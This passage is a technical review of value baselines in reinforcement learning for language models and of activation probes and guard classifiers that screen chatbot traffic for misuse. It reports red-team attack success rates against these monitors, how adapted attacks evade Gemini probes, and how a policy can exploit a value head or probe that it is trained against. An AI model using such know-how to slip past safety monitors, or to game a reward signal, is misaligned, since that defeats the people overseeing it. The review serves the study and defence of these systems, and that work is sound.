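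But every token in a response gets the same advantage, including those in the good steps of a failed solution. Training also has to wait for the slowest response in each group, and a fixed budget of responses covers fewer prompts. The baseline's accuracy improves slowly with group size. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, going from 8 responses to 16 reduces the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13.

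These costs grow with the length of the task, and some developers have returned to value models. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one response per prompt and was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Hou, Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's value model needs to predict at every token. After 400 training steps, the agent scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 when the value model predicted only at the last token of each step in the task, compared with 89.8% when it predicted at every token.

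*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem with pretraining the value model. A value model that has seen only the starting policy's responses can learn that long responses fail, a spurious pattern that stops holding as the policy trains. Only 5.0% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. Pretraining on responses from several policies gave better early predictions, though the two pretraining sets also differed in size.

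For a linear value head, V = w·h, with error e = V − R, the gradient on w is e·h and the gradient that reaches the backbone is e·w. A new head has small weights, so the backbone's gradient is very small at first. In one 35-billion-parameter model, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates. Starting with even smaller weights reduced the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 because the first predictions were less random, but the final losses were close, at 0.24 and 0.21.

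Compared with a modern variant of GRPO, training with a value model raised average scores from 76.4 to 80.5 for that model and from 85.1 to 87.3 for a 397-billion-parameter model. Each training step took 27% to 40% longer.

A value model isn't strictly necessary even with one response per prompt. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline and trained a 30-billion-parameter model stably for 1,450 updates. When Shen and colleagues tried this method on their 35-billion-parameter model, performance rose and then declined, so its stability may depend on the model and task.

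### POISE: reading the value from the policy

A cheaper option is to predict the value from hidden states that the policy has already computed. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, do this with a linear probe in a method called POISE. For Qwen3-4B, the probe takes these inputs:

- the average hidden state of the last 10 prompt tokens at layer 19 of 36;
- the average hidden state of the last 10 reasoning tokens at the same layer;
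- three averages of the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, over the whole response, the reasoning and the answer.

That makes 5,123 numbers. The probe outputs one value for the whole response, so unlike a PPO value head it doesn't distinguish between tokens.

Hidden states from the end of a response contain information about that response, so it is unsafe to compute the response's own baseline from them. In the extreme case, a probe that recognised every correct answer would predict 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, so all advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. In a test on maths, this gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 40.7% when each response supplied its own baseline.

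The probe had a lower average error than a separate value model as large as the policy in 16 of 20 combinations of policy and dataset, and a higher correlation with actual success rates in 18. Each was trained on 4,096 examples. On one maths dataset with Qwen3-4B, the probe's correlation was 0.870 and the value model's was 0.676.

The probe had an advantage, though, because it received a complete response, while the value model received only the prompt. In a similar test, a probe restricted to the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.569. Much of the probe's lead therefore seems to come from having the response as input, and a separate model may well be better at judging a prompt alone.

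The main experiment trained two policies on six kinds of task and tested them on 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Baseline | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | The other response's reward | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | Average reward of the group | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | Separate value model | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | Probe on the policy | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

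The comparison with RLOO is the cleanest because only the baseline differs, and POISE leads by 1.7 and 1.6 points. Its lead over PPO is less convincing because, for Qwen3-4B, it comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, and PPO was slightly ahead on the average of the other 15. POISE's practical advantage is that it roughly matches PPO without training a second large model.

### Giving the value model extra information

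In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) use a "privileged value function", a separate value model that is given information the policy lacks, such as the correct answer. This doesn't bias the expected update as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token being judged. The information can therefore include a reference solution, or other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but not later tokens of the same response.

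The experiments used 4-billion-parameter policies trained on reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku. In every setting, the privileged value model explained more of the variation in rewards than an ordinary one and led to a better policy. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the privileged model was given the solved grid. An ordinary value model did worse there than GRPO's group average.

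The clues in a proper Sudoku already determine its solution, so the solved grid adds no information in the strict sense. It lets the value model judge a move without first solving the puzzle. Even when the text logically determines a value, the hidden state may not support a good estimate of it, because the network hasn't done the necessary computation.

The team also tested a safeguard for poorly trained value models, called TETHER, which mixes two baselines:

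baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other responses + ρ × V_t

The mixture starts at ρ = 0, and after each batch the method updates ρ towards the value that would have predicted the rewards best. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and fell short on Sudoku. The comparisons between ordinary and privileged value models match total compute, but those with the group average don't, and the mismatch favours the value models.

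### Does the final hidden state contain expected reward?

Choi and colleagues found little difference between layers in Qwen3-4B. The probe's correlation with actual success rates was 0.807 at layer 1, 0.834 at layer 19 and 0.827 at layer 35, the deepest they tested. This suggests that the value can be read about as well from the top of the network as from the middle.

However, the probe received the entropy averages at every layer, so the sweep doesn't cleanly separate the layers. Entropy alone had a correlation of 0.780, and the policy computes it from the final hidden state through the unembedding matrix, so even the layer 1 probe used information from the final layer. The result is still good evidence that the final hidden states, taken over a whole response, carry information about expected reward, partly in the form of the policy's confidence. It is weaker evidence about the final hidden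 state at a single token, which is all a standard value head receives.

### Sharing a backbone with the policy

Putting the value head on the policy's backbone saves memory, but the gradient of the value loss, e·w, then flows into the weights that generate text. Early in training, when the errors are large, this can damage the policy. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that training with a shared transformer was unstable unless the transformer was frozen during value updates. That paper studied control tasks and a different kind of reinforcement learning, so the risk may be larger or smaller for language models. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a navigation model for industrial sites that avoids the problem by blocking the value head's gradient before it reaches the backbone.

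Blocking the gradient stops the value head's loss from changing the policy's weights, but policy updates still change the head's input, h. POISE therefore refits its probe at every step on recent responses, and the probe's accuracy stayed stable throughout training.

A shared value head is less exposed to manipulation than a probe that supplies the reward, which a policy can learn to evade. In POISE, the baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, so the policy can't raise its expected advantage by changing the probe's input. PPO with λ below 1 lacks this protection because the predicted values of later tokens enter the advantage, so the policy can gain by writing text that the head overvalues.

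## Safety classifiers in deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots screen conversations for misuse, and the computation required strongly affects how they do it. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again, whereas a probe can use the hidden states that the chatbot already computes. A language model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token, or about a billion even for a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B. A linear probe on every layer of the much larger Qwen2.5-7B adds only about 200,000 operations per token.

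The probe must not change the chatbot's weights, so its designers face the same choice of layer as in the sweeps on frozen models.

### Retraining only the last layers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. They froze the lower layers of a large Claude model and retrained a copy of the last layer to detect prompts asking for help with biological weapons. The frozen layers process the prompt and an added question about whether it is harmful, and the retrained layer completes the question with "harmful" or "not". The chatbot still uses the original last layer to generate its reply.

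One retrained layer detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model. The retrained layer itself uses an estimated 4% or so, though this figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve detection. The best linear probes performed better than a separate classifier using 2% of the main model's compute, but worse than one using 9%.

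Information about harm was therefore available just below the last layer. In early experiments, probe quality had also stayed high up to the final layer, unlike in the academic sweeps that favoured the middle layers. A linear head on the last layer might still not be enough, because the retrained layer has far more weights than a probe and its attention block can gather information from the whole prompt again.

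The test prompts included attacks that people had written against other classifiers. Nobody had yet tried to defeat these ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that Anthropic went on to build for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluates the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

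z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the exchange would not be flagged, although the probe's score alone would have flagged it. Both classifiers use the prompt as well as the response, because some attacks disguise a harmful response so that it looks harmless on its own.

The probe is the all-layer linear head described earlier, applied at every token t to give a logit z_t.

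Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token before the rest of the response exists. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss at every token would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared text. The team made two changes to address this.

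**Smoothing.** Training used the average of the latest 16 logits, written z̄_t, in place of each token's own logit. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single spike doesn't raise an alarm. The deployed system uses an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

**Softmax weighting.** The loss for an exchange is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses ℓ_t at its tokens:

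loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …, with w_t = e^(z̄_t) / (e^(z̄₁) + e^(z̄₂) + …)

The loss gives nearly all the weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmful. Suppose an exchange has smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3. If its label is "harmful", the weighted loss is only 0.06, compared with 2.70 for a plain average, so the loss barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. If its label is "harmless", the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 1.03. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm can stop the whole response.

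The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, after setting every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the classifier used all layers, and more succeeded against every version that used fewer.

This is good evidence for combining layers on a frozen model, but it doesn't identify which layers matter. An all-layer head can reproduce any head on fewer layers by giving the others zero weight, so it should do at least as well when labels are plentiful. Labels apparently were plentiful here, since using more than a quarter of the training data didn't improve the probe.

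### Different errors and lower costs

The probe nearly matched the classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 on these attacks, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were also less rank-correlated with that classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other.

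Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the probe and the separate classifier as complementary. The results fit that description, but the experiment can't show that access to internal states is the reason, because the probe also has a different backbone from the separate classifiers and uses a linear function instead of a fully fine-tuned network. As with ensembles of reward models, a different backbone alone could make the errors less similar.

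The table compares four generations of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
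| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the two classifiers in sequence. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

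The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic emphasises the drop from the 0.38% it reported for the original classifiers in 2025, but both intermediate systems in the table refused less often than the final one, so the probe reduced compute but did not lower the refusal rate.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the two-classifier version. If the two were equally robust, attackers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time.

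### Scaling laws for safety probes

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied how model size and the number of labels affect probes. They built six datasets on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that an AI agent processes). Each dataset consists of minimal pairs, two texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first text states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) and the second that he served in the Marine Corps (false).

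Minimal pairs stop a probe from relying on topic or typical vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases had an AUC of 0.70 or more on 14 publicly available safety datasets, so high scores on such datasets may reflect spurious features.

The team trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, using between 32 and a million labels:

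- The last-token probe is a linear classifier on one layer at the last token of the prompt.
- The all-layer probe follows Constitutional Classifiers++. It scores every token from all layers and takes the highest smoothed score.

They measured the error E = 1 − AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. With N the model's size in billions of parameters and D the number of labels, two laws describe the all-layer probe:

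E(N) = A × N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The first law gives the floor, the error that remains when labels are plentiful. The second gives the distance left to that floor. For the truth dataset and the Qwen2.5 family, A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, so with 10,000 labels the laws predict

E(N) = 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) ≈ 0.096

E(N, D) ≈ 0.096 + 0.404 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600) ≈ 0.140

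More labels could therefore remove about a third of the error, but reducing it below 0.096 would require a larger model. These predictions are approximate, as the second law was off by 0.03 on average for the Qwen2.5 measurements. When Wu and Wei fitted the laws to a family's smaller models and predicted the error of the next size up, 72% of the predictions at the largest number of labels were within 0.02 of the measured error.

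### When the all-layer probe overtakes

The last-token probe approaches its error floor with far fewer labels than the all-layer probe. On Qwen2.5-7B, its error falls halfway from chance to its floor with about 100 labels, compared with about 2,100 for the all-layer probe. Its error falls more gradually after that, so its label law needs an extra constant.

On the truth dataset, the last-token probe outperformed the all-layer probe at every model size when there were few labels. The all-layer probe first took the lead at 10,000 labels for the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 for the four smaller ones. The laws, fitted to models with up to 14 billion parameters, predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model. In the measurements, it did so at 9,100.

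With a million labels, the all-layer probe's lead in AUC was 0.08 on the smallest model but less than 0.005 on the two largest. Even that small lead could matter in deployment, because false-alarm rates below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC. Two classifiers with nearly the same AUC could therefore differ greatly at the strict thresholds that companies use.

### Which layers the last-token probe used

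In their main experiments, Wu and Wei chose the last-token probe's layer from those at 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the model's depth, with a few more options for one model family. They also tested every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models on the truth dataset with 100,000 labels.

| Model | Best layer | Depth | Error reduction compared with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
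| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

The last layer was never the best. The test set has 36,000 examples, so gaps this large can't be explained by picking the best of many layers. All the probes for a given model have the same number of weights and use the same token, so this is a cleaner comparison of layers than the one between the two kinds of probe.

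The last layer's disadvantage shrinks as models grow, so it may be smaller still in the largest commercial chatbots. The choice of token also matters. The probe reads a chat-template token just before the reply begins, where the last layer has to predict the reply's first token, whereas a reward head usually reads a token at the end of a finished response.

The sweep covers base models, whereas deployed chatbots have had further training. The last-token probe's error was 13% to 40% lower on the chat versions of the same seven models than on the base models. Wu and Wei don't report a full layer sweep for the chat versions.

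### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The probes read one fixed layer from the middle of the model rather than the final hidden state. The findings informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini.

The team's main difficulty was prompt length. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on prompts of up to a million tokens. Averaging token scores fails badly on long prompts. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is −0.999.

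Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If a harmless prompt contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, about 9% of such prompts will trigger it.

The team's chosen probe passes each token's hidden state through a small MLP, computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window, and takes the highest result. The weighted error in the table gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

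| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention over all tokens, long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
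| Attention in ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

All five production probes use the same layer, so the differences in their performance come from how they process and combine tokens and from their training data.

Kramár and colleagues also sent the roughly 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. They did not compare their probes with an all-layer probe. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the classifier.

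### Guard models with a head on the last layer

A guard model has its own backbone, which developers can train for the task without affecting the chatbot. Two recent guard models use the last layer.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, which has two classifier heads. One classifies the user's prompt at the prompt's last token, and the other classifies the response at every token. Each head multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, normalises the result, and predicts a risk level and a harm category.

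The guard's developers had labels only for whole responses, so they created a label for every token. They had several language models continue each unsafe response from every point in the text. They then found the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe and a judge model also classified the text so far as unsafe, and labeled every token from there on as unsafe. In use, the guard raises an alarm only after it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe.

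The streaming guards score about two points lower in F1 than versions that write out a verdict. The developers attribute this to judging responses before they are complete. That can't be the whole reason, because the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard also scored lower on English prompts (88.3 versus 90.0), where its head receives the complete prompt.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) places a linear head on the final hidden state of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its predecessor generated a label as text, and repeating that after every token would take a lot of computation. The head instead classifies every prefix in one pass. Its weights had to be initialized carefully because the usual random weights would make an untrained head's predictions confident but random. The final hidden state has 1,024 coordinates with a typical size of 4.2, so weights with the usual standard deviation of 0.02 produce logits with a standard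 deviation of 0.02 × √1024 × 4.2 ≈ 2.7.

*PGuard* (2026), by contrast, uses the chatbot's own hidden states from three layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 20, 24 and 28.

### Layers, tokens and weights

These systems differ in several ways at once, so their results can't show which layer is best.

| System | Backbone | Layers | Tokens | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (first stage) | The chatbot | All | Every token, smoothed | Linear |
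| Gemini probe | The chatbot | One in the middle | Ten-token windows | MLP and attention |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Separate | Last | Last prompt token, every response token | Two linear maps with normalisation between them |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Separate | Last | Every response token | Linear |

Wu and Wei's main comparison also changes several things at once. On Qwen2.5-7B, the all-layer probe uses 28 layers instead of one, every token instead of the last, 100,352 weights instead of 3,584, and a different loss. The layer ablation for Constitutional Classifiers++ is better controlled, but using fewer layers still means using fewer weights.

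Another of Wu and Wei's experiments suggests that tokens account for much of the difference. They kept a single layer and learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. With 10,000 labels on Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the last-token probe's error by 0.040. With that many labels, the all-layer probe had not yet overtaken the last-token probe. The two results come from different test sets, so the comparison is only approximate. Larger heads made little difference. Replacing the linear head with a small MLP lowered the AUC by an average of 0.001 to 0.004 across 13 models.

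One could separate these factors by training four probes with the same labels and loss, one for each combination of layers (one or all) and tokens (the last or every one). Compressing the all-layer vector to the length of a single hidden state would keep the number of weights equal. The most relevant measure would be the share of attacks missed at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, tested on a chat model against attackers who can adapt to each probe.
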